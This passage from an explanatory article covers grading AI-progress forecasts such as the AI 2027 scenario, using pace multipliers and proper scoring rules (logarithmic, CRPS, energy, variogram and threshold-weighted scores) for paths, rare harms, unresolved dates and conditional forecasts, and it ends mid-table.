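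He also found that risks had arrived earlier than the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities by itself. In the scenario, an AI system has such skills in early 2027, at least 21 months after publication, but they arrived after about 12 months. That is a multiplier of 1.75 or more, compared with about 0.4 for SWE-bench at the end of 2025.

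### The pace the authors expected

*AI 2027* told a faster story than most of its authors expected, so a multiplier below 1 doesn't show that they were too optimistic. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was already 2028, a year later than in the story. Counting from April 2025 to the middle of each year gives 27 months for the story and 39 for his median, a multiplier of 0.69. The group's 65% was therefore close to the pace he expected.

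Readers of *Checking in on AI-2027* also pointed out that a story made of the most likely next steps tends to predict events too early, because a step can finish very late but only a little early. If each of five steps most often takes four months but averages six, the story lasts 20 months while the real sequence averages 30, a multiplier of 0.67. Lifland replied that the scenario does not strictly follow this method, but mixes likely steps with adjustments to keep the whole plausible.

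### From a grade to a new date

AI Futures Project also uses its multiplier to make new forecasts. The formula is

new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace multiplier.

This is the same as finding how far into the story reality has got and dividing the story's remaining time by the multiplier. The group's August calculation starts at 2025.25 (the start of April 2025) and puts the Automated Coder at 2027.0. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

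| Pace multiplier | Rescaled date for the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | early 2028 |
| 0.65 | end of 2027 |
| 0.75 | mid-2027 |
| 0.90 | spring 2027 |

At a pace of 65%, the February grading put the whole takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence, between late 2027 and mid-2029. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) cited the same pace as a reason to expect the Automated Coder in 2028. If reality instead stays about three months behind the story, as in the constant-lag example, the Automated Coder arrives in April 2027.

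The formula assumes that the scenario has the right shape and that reality will keep the same pace relative to it. A good grade doesn't establish either assumption. The earlier forecast of runaway growth had 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15 doublings at dates 0 to 4. If actual growth is one doubling per period, the third doubling comes at date 3 instead of date 2, so the multiplier is 0.67. Rescaling then puts the fifteenth doubling at date 6, but steady growth would not reach it until date 15.

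*AI 2027* also predicts an acceleration after the period covered by most of the graded predictions. One reader of the Second Thoughts article described the scenario as two stories, with ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a massive break, and objected that the first doesn't imply the second. The article's author thought that believers and sceptics would make much the same predictions until very capable AI arrived. Lifland expected useful evidence before then but thought it would be hard to interpret without care.

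The group doesn't rely fully on a constant pace either. It expected growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, so it adjusted for this with its own model and moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo moved his Automated Coder forecast, which assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, only one month earlier because of the 75% estimate.

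A grader can test the assumption by following the same measure through several levels. In the runaway example, the multiplier is 1 at the first doubling, 0.67 at the third and 0.43 at the seventh. A steady fall like this means the predicted acceleration is missing. A steady rise towards 1 suggests a constant lag, in which case the grader should delay all the remaining dates by the same amount instead of lengthening the wait for each.

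The average multiplier can hide a recent change, so the grader should also calculate the pace between gradings. If the multiplier was 0.65 after nine months and 0.75 after 16, events progressed through 0.75 × 16 − 0.65 × 9 = 6.15 months of the scenario in seven months, a pace of 0.88. For *AI 2027* this is only a rough illustration, because the two gradings covered different predictions.

The assumption also fails if different parts of the scenario keep moving at different speeds. The published multipliers range from 0.17 to 1.16, and even without the research speedup the lowest is 0.44, so no single multiplier can correct all the dates. Stretching the calendar also can't fix the order of events when it differs from the forecast, as with the software vulnerabilities, because it changes only the dates.

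The hardest test will come when AI speeds up AI research as much as the scenario depends on. *AI 2027* has research going 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. At 0.65 times the scenario's pace, that would happen by the end of 2027. If the speedup reaches that level and capabilities don't start improving faster, the scenario is wrong about the speedup's effect, and assuming a slower pace won't fix the forecast.

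## Score probabilities over whole paths

The size and timing errors of a single predicted curve don't show how confident the forecaster was in it. A forecaster can express uncertainty by giving probabilities to several paths, such as a 50% chance that time horizon doubles once a year and a 50% chance that it doubles three times a year. To grade such a forecast, you need a proper scoring rule, and correlation isn't one. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

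### Correlation can reward a false forecast

As forecasts A and B showed, shifting or stretching a forecast leaves its correlation with the outcome unchanged. If a forecaster's prize depends on correlation, she therefore gains nothing by getting the level right. If a dramatic forecast would bring her more attention, she can exaggerate without lowering her score. Her confidence doesn't affect the score either, because the formula doesn't include probabilities.

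If a forecaster is unsure, correlation can give a false forecast a better expected score than an honest one. With two dates, the correlation is 1 if she gets the direction right and −1 if she gets it wrong. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI company's revenue will fall by $1 billion and a 40% chance that it will rise by $10 billion. On average she expects a rise of $3.4 billion, which is also the best single answer under squared error. If she reports a rise, her expected correlation is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, but if she reports a fall, it is +0.2. This happens because correlation divides by the outcome's spread, so a small fall counts as much as a large rise.

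### Probabilities for one date

A forecaster may give a probability density f, a curve whose area over any range is the probability of that range. The logarithmic score is then

logarithmic score = −log₂ f(y),

where y is the outcome and lower is better. Suppose two people forecast growth in time horizon with bell-shaped normal distributions centred on 4 doublings, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 2. If growth is 4 doublings, they score 1.33 and 2.33. If it is 7, they score 7.82 and 3.95. The more confident forecaster gains one point when the centre is right and loses almost four when it is three doublings off.

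For a whole path, f is the joint density of all the values, which equals the density of the first value, times the density of the second given the first, and so on. The path's logarithmic score is therefore the sum of the scores for each step. The logarithmic score also avoids the earlier problem of scale. Switching from minutes to doublings changes every forecaster's score by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

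The main drawback of the logarithmic score is that it needs a density, while many forecasts come from simulations that produce only sample paths. Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, warn that the results can depend heavily on how the grader approximates the density from the samples. The score also gives no credit for probability placed close to the outcome. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* adds that the score is sensitive to outliers, so tuning a model to it may produce distributions that are too wide.

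The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, works with samples:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast, and E is the average over all draws. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two draws, which offsets part of the penalty for uncertainty.

Without the second term, the rule would reward forecasters for claiming more certainty than they have. Suppose a forecaster thinks that 1, 2 and 3 doublings are equally likely. With only the first term, her expected score is 0.89 if she reports this and 0.67 if she claims to be certain of 2, and lower is better. With both terms, the honest report has an expected score of 0.44, while the false claim still has 0.67. A grader who just averages the errors of all the simulated paths is using only the first term.

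You can also get the CRPS by turning the forecast into a yes-or-no forecast for every threshold, calculating the Brier score for each, and adding up the scores (strictly, integrating). If the forecast gives equal chances to 1 and 3 and the outcome is 3, the Brier score is 0.25 at every threshold between 1 and 3 and zero elsewhere, so the CRPS is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The CRPS has the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast with no spread it equals the absolute error.

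Many forecasters publish only a median and a few ranges. The weighted interval score suits this format. For a range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α,

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range).

A wide range costs something even if it contains the outcome, and a miss costs more the surer the forecaster was. With a median m and K ranges, the full score is

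weighted interval score = [½|y − m| + Σ (α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½).

Suppose two forecasters both give a median of 5 doublings, but one gives an 80% range of 3 to 7 and the other gives 4 to 6. Their forecasts are graded with the weighted interval score, where lower is better. If the outcome is 6, the wider forecast scores 0.60 and the narrower one 0.47. If the outcome is 8, the wider forecast scores 1.93 and the narrower one 2.47. As the number of evenly spaced quantiles increases, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

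### Two forecasts with the same odds for each year

The CRPS and the weighted interval score evaluate one date at a time, and averaging them over all dates doesn't change that. Suppose two people forecast the number of time horizon doublings in each of the next two years. Forecast F1 gives equal chances to the paths (1, 1) and (3, 3), so the pace is either slow in both years or fast in both. Forecast F2 gives equal chances to (1, 3) and (3, 1), so one year is slow and the other is fast. The outcome is (3, 3).

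Both forecasts give even odds of 1 or 3 doublings for each year, so both have a CRPS of 0.5 in each year. But someone planning two years ahead would expect time horizon to grow either 4-fold or 64-fold under F1, and would be certain of 16-fold growth under F2. It actually grew 64-fold.

The energy score extends the CRPS to whole paths by replacing the distance between two numbers with the straight-line distance between two paths, written ‖ ‖:

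energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

The distance between two paths is the square root of the sum of their squared differences at each date. For F1, the path (1, 1) is 2.83 from the outcome and (3, 3) matches it, so the average distance is 1.41. Two random draws from F1 are 2.83 apart half the time and identical otherwise, so their average distance is also 1.41, and half of that is 0.71. The energy score is 1.41 − 0.71, which is 0.71 when calculated from unrounded values. For F2, both paths are 2 from the outcome and half the average distance between draws is again 0.71, so the score is 2 − 0.71 = 1.29.

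The score must use unsquared distances. With squared distances, it would depend only on the average path, which is (2, 2) in both forecasts, so both would score 2.

The variogram score compares the differences between dates:

variogram score = Σ (E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ − |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of dates i and j, and p is the order, which is 1 here. The grader can give some pairs more weight than others. In the outcome, growth is the same in both years, so the difference is 0. F1 predicts a difference of 0 and scores 0. F2 predicts a difference of 2 and scores 4. (Some versions of the formula count each pair twice, which would make it 8.)

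| Score | F1 | F2 | F1 moved up by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, average of both years | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| Energy score | 0.71 | 1.29 | 12.02 |
| Variogram score | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The last column shows a forecast of 11 or 13 doublings in each year. Its variogram score is still perfect, because adding ten doublings to both years doesn't change the difference between them. Like correlation, the variogram score doesn't penalize a forecast for having the wrong level. It is proper but not strictly proper, because many false forecasts tie with the honest one.

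The variogram score penalizes stretching. The earlier forecasts A, B, C and D, treated as certain, score 50, 0, 12.5 and 5. Forecast A, which grew at twice the real speed and had a perfect correlation, now ranks last. But forecast B, which was one doubling too low throughout, scores better than D, the most accurate of the four.

The variogram score has another weakness on growth curves. It uses absolute differences, so it can't distinguish a rise from a fall of the same size. A forecast that time horizon would halve in every period in which it actually doubled would have received a perfect score of 0. For AI progress, it's safer to score the signed growth between dates, for instance with the CRPS.

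The energy score is strictly proper, so someone who believes F1 expects a better score from reporting F1 (0.71) than from reporting F2 (1.29). This is true only on average, over the outcomes the forecaster thinks might happen. If the outcome had been (1, 3), F2 would have scored 0.71 and F1 1.29, even if F1 had been the more sensible forecast.

### How well the scores detect errors

A strictly proper score favours the truth on average, but the difference in score between the true distribution and a wrong one may be too small to notice. Pinson and Tastu raised this concern about the energy score in 2013, after finding it more sensitive to errors in the predicted averages than to errors in how the values vary together. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* reports that Scheuerer and Hamill confirmed the weakness in 2015 with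 more values per forecast, and proposed the variogram score as a remedy.

Ziel and Berk reran the 2013 experiment and disagreed with its conclusion. In one case, a forecaster predicts a correlation of 0.3 between two quantities whose true correlation is −0.8. This error raises the energy score by only about 5%, the variogram score by about 25%, and the Dawid-Sebastiani score, which uses only the predicted averages, variances and correlations, by about 175%. Ziel and Berk argue that such percentages are the wrong measure, because adding a constant to every score would change them without changing how the forecasters rank. A grader needs to know whether the difference in scores is large compared with its random variation.

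They therefore used the Diebold-Mariano test, which divides the average difference between two forecasts' scores by its standard error. They simulated 512 outcomes with a true correlation of 0 and represented each forecast with 16,384 samples. A test value of about 4 or more is strong evidence of an error. The energy score reached that level when the predicted correlation was at least 0.4 or at most −0.5, and the variogram score reached it when the predicted correlation was at least 0.6 or at most −0.5. The Dawid-Sebastiani score, which suits the normal distributions in this experiment, was only slightly more sensitive than the energy score.

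Another of their tests has someone take one shower every morning, at six, seven or eight. A false forecast gives each hour an independent one-in-three chance of a shower, so it predicts no shower on about 30% of mornings and three showers on about 4%. The CRPS can't detect the error, because the odds for each hour are right. The energy score distinguished the true forecast from this one and from six other false ones, using 32 outcomes per experiment. The variogram and Dawid-Sebastiani scores each missed at least one of the false forecasts.

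Ziel and Berk also proposed their own score. It replaces each value with its percentile in the forecast for that date, which leaves only the way the dates vary together, known as the copula. They multiply the energy score of these percentiles by the average CRPS rather than adding the two, because the CRPS depends on the units and the copula part doesn't. In the example above, the error raised the combined score by about 12%, more than twice as much as it raised the energy score. But the combined score did worse than the plain energy score on the Diebold-Mariano test, and with nine hours instead of three it could no longer detect the forecast with independent showers. It also needs many past forecasts to correct the percentiles when the odds for single dates are wrong, so it isn't much use for grading a single AI forecast.

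Ziel and Berk's test on real data supports their preference for the energy score. They forecast monthly airline passenger numbers a year ahead, for 19 overlapping periods. In one version of a forecasting model the random errors were independent from month to month, in another they moved together as closely as possible, and in a third they moved in opposite directions. The CRPS was 28.3 for all three, while the energy scores were 121, 197 and 203. However, the variogram score was better for some models with linked errors than for the independent-error model, although the paths from those linked-error models looked implausible when plotted. Ziel and Berk concluded that a score that is only proper should never be used without a strictly proper one.

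A broader study had less encouraging results. In *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023) simulated 19 kinds of forecasting error, making each just large enough for the logarithmic score to detect it 80% of the time with 30 outcomes. They then measured how often other scores detected the same errors in forecasts of 16 to 4,096 values at once. At the 5% significance level they used, a score that ignored an error completely would still appear to detect it 5% of the time.

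| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid-Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong average for every value | 77–84% | 76–83% | 10% | 38% |
| Missing correlation between all values | 8–9% | 21–25% | 24% | 51% |
| Missing skew (one tail longer than the other) | 26–33% | 9% | 8% | 7% |
| One cluster of outcomes instead of two | 9% | 9–10% | 8% | 7% |

These are averages over all the forecast lengths, using the number of forecast samples that worked best. The ranges come from two ways of calculating the same score. The last row matters for anyone who thinks AI progress will either boom or stall. If they are right, a forecast with a single broad peak in the middle is wrong, but none of these scores would reliably detect the error with 30 outcomes.

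Marcotte and colleagues also built a forecast of solar power with 9,864 values and introduced three errors that would have cost a power company money. When they removed the correlations between values, the energy and variogram scores always detected the error, but the CRPS detected it only 5% of the time. When they added a small constant to every value, the CRPS always detected the error, but the energy score detected it 19% of the time and the variogram score 5%. All three scores did reasonably well only on the third error, a 5% increase in every value, which they detected 75 to 85% of the time.

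An AI forecast with five yearly values is much shorter than any of these, which should help, but it has only one outcome instead of 30, which is a larger problem. By the same method, having a single outcome reduces the logarithmic score's chance of detecting these errors from 80% to about 12%.

The errors in the study were small, however, and in the tests with 16 values, the wrong averages were off by less than a quarter of a standard deviation. AI forecasters can disagree by much more. For example, METR's trend since 2019 gives 3.7 doublings over two years, while its trend since 2024 gives 8.2. If two forecasters centre normal distributions on these values, each with a standard deviation of one doubling, and the outcome is 4 doublings, their logarithmic scores differ by about 12.7 bits, because the first forecaster considered that outcome about 6,500 times as likely as the second did. One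 outcome can settle a disagreement that large, but not a subtle disagreement about how the values in different years are related.

### Score the features you care about

A grader can choose a few features of the path and score each separately, rather than depend on one general score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* gives two rules that keep the scoring proper. The grader can apply any fixed calculation to both the forecast paths and the outcome, then use a proper score on the results. The grader can also add up several proper scores, as long as none has a negative weight.

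The first rule works because beliefs about a path imply beliefs about anything you can calculate from it. Someone who believes F1 also believes that total growth will be either 2 or 6 doublings, with equal probability. A proper score for total growth rewards them for reporting those probabilities. The rule also allows graders to convert minutes to doublings before scoring.

For AI forecasts, useful features include the level at the end, the slope, the change in pace and the date of a peak. In the example, total growth was 6 doublings. F1 has a CRPS of 1 for total growth, and F2, which predicted 4 doublings, has a CRPS of 2. The pace didn't change between the two years, so the CRPS for the change in pace is 0 for F1 and 1 for F2. Shifting F1 up by ten leaves its score for the change in pace at 0 but raises its score for total growth to 17. Scoring both features therefore reveals an error that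 the variogram score missed.

The date of a peak works the same way. Suppose a forecaster publishes 1,000 paths for yearly spending on AI data centres. Spending peaks in 2027 in 300 of them, in 2028 in 500 and in 2029 in 200. The CRPS is 0.13 years if the real peak comes in 2028 and 0.73 years if it comes in 2029. The forecaster gets partial credit for a near miss and avoids the double penalty for predicting the peak in the wrong year.

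A sum of feature scores is usually not strictly proper, because two different forecasts can agree on every chosen feature. Adding the energy score with a positive weight makes the total strictly proper. The grader should choose features and weights before the outcome is known, especially since doublings and years have no common unit.

The choice of what to score can change which forecast ranks best. In one simulation, *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* compares four incorrect forecasts with nearly the same CRPS. One is slightly too high, one is too narrow, one is too wide, and one has tails of the wrong shape. The forecast with the wrong tails gives the best estimate of the level that outcomes exceed 25% of the time, while the forecast that is too high gives the best estimate of the level they exceed 5% of the time. A company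 that must be ready for unusually fast progress may therefore prefer a different forecast than a company planning for a typical year.

The same paper suggests splitting a large forecast into small groups of neighbouring values and adding up their energy scores. In its simulations on a 20 by 20 map, this was better than one energy score for the whole map at detecting errors in how the values varied together. For a long series of AI measurements, a grader could do the same with groups of two or three consecutive dates.

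### What a forecaster should publish

The format of the forecast determines which scores a grader can use.

| Published forecast | Suitable score | What the grader can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled paths | Energy score, with the CRPS for single dates and chosen features | Fine details, if there are too few paths |
| Median and ranges for each date | Weighted interval score | How the dates go together |
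| Formula for the joint density | Logarithmic score | Whether a miss was near or far |
| One path without probabilities | Errors and skill | How sure the forecaster was |

Sampled paths are the most useful, because a grader can calculate every other feature from them. If the forecast comes from a simulation, the forecaster can run the model many times with settings drawn at random from a stated distribution, and save the results in a file with one row per path and one column per date. Each row must stay intact, because sorting the values separately for each date would keep the odds for each year but turn F2 into F1.

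In the shower test, Ziel and Berk needed about 1,000 paths for the energy score to give stable results against three of the seven false forecasts. Even 16,384 paths may not have been enough against the two hardest. Since an extra run of a simple model takes little compute, 10,000 paths is a reasonable minimum for a forecast of a few dates.

Forecasters who rely on judgment can instead publish quantiles for each date, such as the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. F1 and F2 would look identical in this format. Adding these percentiles for total growth would distinguish them, because F1's would range from 2 to 6 doublings and F2's would all be 4. A grader can apply the weighted interval score to total growth just as to any single date.

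A scenario without probabilities can't receive a proper score, because a proper score compares the outcome with the probabilities the forecaster assigned. Hardly any author means a scenario as certain, and if the grader treated it that way, the logarithmic score would be infinite as soon as one detail was wrong. The CRPS would reduce to the absolute error, which would be the same whether the author thought the scenario had a 90% or a 10% chance.

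Even a single probability helps a grader score a trajectory. One *AI 2027* author suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning a 20% chance that events would move faster. The quantile score for that claim multiplies the error by 0.2 if the outcome is below the stated 80th percentile and by 0.8 if it is above. With the scenario's own pace as 1 and the measured pace as 0.65, the score is 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07. If events had moved at 1.35 times the scenario's pace, the error would have been the same size but the score would have been 0.28. Labeling a scenario as fast therefore reduces the penalty if events turn out slower but increases it if they turn out faster.

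## Score forecasts of risks, rare events and dates not yet reached

Proper scoring rules need outcomes, and many forecasts of AI risk have none yet. The predicted date may be ten years away, or the forecaster may have given a disaster a one-in-a-thousand chance. Some forecasts assume conditions that no longer hold. A grader can still score many of these forecasts, but good forecasters often score only slightly better than bad ones, and some common shortcuts give the worse forecaster the better score.

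### Dates that have not arrived

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability distribution for the date of an event, and the event hasn't happened by the grading date T. The grader then knows only that the true date is later than T. If F(T) is the probability she gave to arrival by T, her logarithmic score is

−ln(1 − F(T)).

If the event happened at an earlier date y, her score is −ln f(y) as usual, where f is her probability density. (Natural logarithms are convenient here because −ln(1 − p) is close to p when p is small. One natural unit is 1.44 bits.) Both cases follow from the censored likelihood score, which *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes as a way to concentrate on one range of outcomes. Here the range is every date up to T.

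The CRPS adds up squared errors over all dates, so the grader can simply stop at T:

cut-off CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz, from the start to T.

The term 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the event has happened by date z and 0 if it hasn't. *Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) describes software that calculates scores of this kind from sampled forecasts. Changing any date after T to T, in both the samples and the outcome, and then calculating the ordinary CRPS gives the score.

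For example, one forecaster thinks an event is equally likely at any time in the next five years, and another says the next ten. The grader scores them after three years.

| Situation after three years | Score | Five-year forecast | Ten-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event hasn't happened | Logarithmic | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Event hasn't happened | Cut-off CRPS | 0.36 years | 0.09 years |
| Event happened after one year | Logarithmic | 1.61 | 2.30 |
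| Event happened after one year | Cut-off CRPS | 0.76 years | 1.29 years |

Leaving out the questions that are still open favours forecasters who expect everything soon. Suppose the two forecasters predict many such events, and the ten-year forecast is right about all of them. After three years, 30% of the events have happened, and on those the five-year forecaster has the better logarithmic score, 1.61 against 2.30. Counting the other 70% as well gives the ten-year forecaster the better average, 0.94 against 1.12.

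A grader learns little from a single event that hasn't happened if both forecasters thought it unlikely to happen by now. If one gave it a 10% chance and the other gave it 1%, they score 0.105 and 0.010. The difference is about 0.1 natural units, so the outcome was only 1.1 times as likely under the second forecast. Someone who thought the two forecasters equally credible beforehand should now favour the second by 52 to 48. If the event had happened, the difference would have been 2.3 units in favour of the first.

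Evidence builds up over time. If the first forecaster gives 10% for every year and the second gives 1%, 32 years without the event are 20 times as likely under the second forecast as under the first. Larger probabilities can be graded sooner. AI Futures Project's model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. One of the group's members thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. If no such system exists by then, the model will score 1.20 and he will score 0.92.

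Neither cut-off score depends on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability after T. A forecaster who expects the event in 2035 and one who thinks it will never happen therefore get the same score until 2035 is near.

### Harms with a chance of one in a thousand

Rare events cause a similar problem even after the deadline has passed. If the true chance of a harm is p and the forecast is q, the error adds (q − p)² to the expected Brier score, as in the earlier algebra. To the expected logarithmic score it adds

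p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Suppose the true chance of a harm is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. Compared with forecasting 0.1%, this tenfold overstatement worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.00008 and their expected logarithmic score by 0.0067. A forecaster who calls the harm impossible does even better on the Brier score, which worsens by only 0.000001, but ranks last on the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit. The logarithmic score is therefore safer for rare harms, provided that forecasters know in advance that they will receive an infinite penalty if they forecast zero and the harm occurs.

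A grader can work out how many cases are needed from the same figures. Each case without harm favours the 0.1% forecast over the 1% forecast by 0.009 units. After about 330 such cases in a row, the record is 20 times as likely under the 0.1% forecast as under the 1% forecast. A single harm during the series favours the 1% forecast by 2.3 units, which cancels about 254 cases without harm. If the question comes up once a quarter, 330 cases take more than 80 years.

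A grader can collect cases faster by pooling different questions. Fifty questions a year about rare harms would supply 330 cases in under seven years if the questions were independent. Questions about AI harms often won't be independent, because one widely used system could cause several of the harms at once.

Breaking the forecast into steps also helps, because some steps resolve more often than the whole. A 0.1% chance of a major AI-assisted attack this year might consist of a 50% chance that a system can do what the attack requires, a 10% chance that somebody then attempts it, and a 2% chance that the attempt succeeds. Tests can show within a year whether a system has that capability. But a good record on capability forecasts doesn't validate the 2%. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long-term, vague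 ones.

### When only the disasters count

People tend to judge forecasters after a disaster. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the press celebrated economists who had predicted it. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison each for failing to warn the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015.

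If graders look only at cases in which a disaster occurred, forecasters do best by always predicting disaster. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. For a yes-or-no event, the logarithmic score of a forecast q is −ln q when the event occurs. If graders ignore the cases in which it doesn't occur, q = 100% gives the best score whatever the forecaster believes.

The same thing happens with forecasts of size. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each partly predictable and partly random. One forecaster knew the predictable part, one always gave the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" knew the predictable part but deliberately added 2.5 to every forecast. The outcomes had a standard deviation of 1, so the extremist's forecasts were far too high.

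| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist forecaster scored by far the worst over all outcomes but the best on the largest 5%. This reversal disappeared when most of the variation was predictable, because the informed forecaster then predicted the large outcomes. AI risks are unlikely to be that predictable.

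The last column shows a repair. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where w(z) is a weight that the grader chooses for each level z. With a weight of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, the score depends only on what the forecaster said about levels above the threshold. (A weight of 1 before a date and 0 after it gives the cut-off CRPS for dates.) The weight applies to the levels and not to the outcome, so quiet cases still count, and the score stays proper.

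Suppose an accident causes $20 billion of damage in one year out of ten and none in the others. An alarmist predicts $20 billion every year, while a careful forecaster gives it a 10% chance each year. With a threshold of $10 billion, the alarmist scores 0 in a disaster year and the careful forecaster scores 8.1 (lower is better). In a quiet year, the alarmist scores 10 and the careful forecaster scores 0.1. The alarmist therefore does better if only disaster years are scored, but over all ten years the careful forecaster does much better, averaging 0.9 against the alarmist's 9.

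Another option is to score only the forecast's distribution of severity, given that the threshold has been passed. This outcome-weighted score is also proper, but it doesn't measure the probability the forecaster gave to passing the threshold, which needs a separate score. It also fails when none of the forecaster's sampled outcomes exceeds the threshold. Allen, Bhend and colleagues (2022) therefore recommend the threshold-weighted score, or a close relative of it, for dangerous weather in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather*.

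Several moderate events can also combine to cause great harm, as when days of ordinary heavy rain cause a flood. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) extends the method to such cases with threshold-weighted versions of the energy and variogram scores. An AI forecaster could use these scores for a danger that arises only when capable systems, easy access and weak defences occur together.

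Weighting can make it harder to tell a true forecast from a false one. Lerch and colleagues compared a true normal distribution with a false one that had heavier tails, and tested how often each score led to the right choice. With thresholds far out in the tail, the ordinary logarithmic score revealed the difference much more often than the weighted scores, which discarded most of the data. Allen defends weighted scores on the grounds that when they do reveal a difference, it is easier to interpret. A grader should probably report the ordinary score first and the weighted one next to it, with a threshold fixed in advance.

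It's also safe to select cases by what the forecaster said. For example, a grader can take every forecast that gave a disaster at least a 10% chance and check whether about the right share of those disasters happened.

### What scores can't detect in the tail

Under mild conditions, no proper scoring rule can fully test a forecast of the most extreme outcomes, even with a well-chosen weight. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved this in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*. Earlier work had shown it for the weighted CRPS.

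Their argument mixes a small share λ of a distribution H with a heavy tail into the true distribution G:

false forecast = λH + (1 − λ)G.

A false forecast can be built by mixing the true distribution with a small share λ of a distribution H that has a heavier tail. Its expected score is worse than the true forecast's by at most λ/(1 − λ) times a constant that doesn't depend on λ, so the difference can be made as small as anyone likes by reducing λ. But however small λ is, H dominates the mixture far enough out, so the false forecast still has the wrong kind of tail.

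For example, suppose yearly losses from some technology follow an exponential distribution with an average of $1 billion. The chance of a loss above $100 billion is then less than one in 10⁴³. A false forecast gives 99.9% weight to this distribution and 0.1% to one in which the chance of a loss above $x billion is 1/x². It puts the chance of a loss above $100 billion at one in ten million, more than 10³⁶ times the true chance. Yet whatever the loss turns out to be, the false forecast's logarithmic score is at most about 0.001 worse than the true distribution's.

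*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) strengthens the theorem and concludes that proper scores offer no advantage for judging whether a forecast has the right kind of tail. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users often care about something less extreme, such as a high percentile. A forecaster can state the loss that has a 1% chance of being exceeded, and a grader with enough cases can check it with a proper score. AI catastrophes have no long record of smaller losses to extrapolate from, so the shape of the far tail remains an assumption that readers have to judge on its merits.

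### Forecasts with conditions

AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The group adopted this assumption because the documentation for its earlier forecasts implied an allowance for deliberate slowdowns, while some of the forecasters assumed there would be none. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, so the assumption has already partly failed.

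A conditional forecast is void if its condition fails before the outcome can show whether the forecast was right. The grader should then give no score, much as a bookmaker returns the stakes when a match is cancelled. But a short pause by one company doesn't make everything void, and a grader can still score a forecast in several situations:

- The milestone arrives before the predicted date in spite of the pauses. The forecast was then too late, and without the pauses the error would have been at least as large.
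- The error is much larger than the delay. If a forecaster predicted mid-2027, the milestone arrives in December 2028, and the pauses cost at most three months, the forecast was still at least 14 months too early.
- The forecast also covered the time before the first pause. The grader can use the pause as the cut-off date T.

The last method, the cut-off score, is fair only if the reason for stopping had nothing to do with how close the event was. Suppose one person gave a 30% chance of arrival before the pause and another gave 5%. They score 0.36 and 0.05, so the second looks better. But if the company paused because its newest model was about to reach the milestone, the first person may have understood the situation better.

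Forecasters can also abuse conditions. If they decide afterwards what counts as a slowdown, they can excuse any late milestone. They should state in advance who will decide and how long a pause must last to count. They should also give the probability that the condition will hold, so that the logarithmic score can be split into one part for the condition and one for the milestone. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance of no deliberate slowdown and, if there is none, a 60% chance of the milestone by 2029. If there is no slowdown and the milestone arrives by 2029, the score is −ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 = 0.73, where lower is better. If there is a slowdown, the 60% forecast is void and the score is −ln 0.2 = 1.61.

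AI Futures Project considers its conditional forecast more informative than one that allows for slowdowns of various sizes. That may be true for readers who want to understand the technology, but those who want to know when the system will exist also need the probability that allows for slowdowns.

### Warnings that people heed

Sarma and colleagues want forecasts to show how an outcome depends on what decision-makers do, because decision-makers can't tell from a 20% chance alone whether acting would help. A useful warning of this sort may lead them to prevent the event, and ordinary scoring would then penalize the forecast.

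Suppose a forecaster thinks an attack has a 40% chance if the government does nothing and a 5% chance if it acts. The government acts on any warning of 20% or more.

| Stated probability | What the government does | Expected Brier score |
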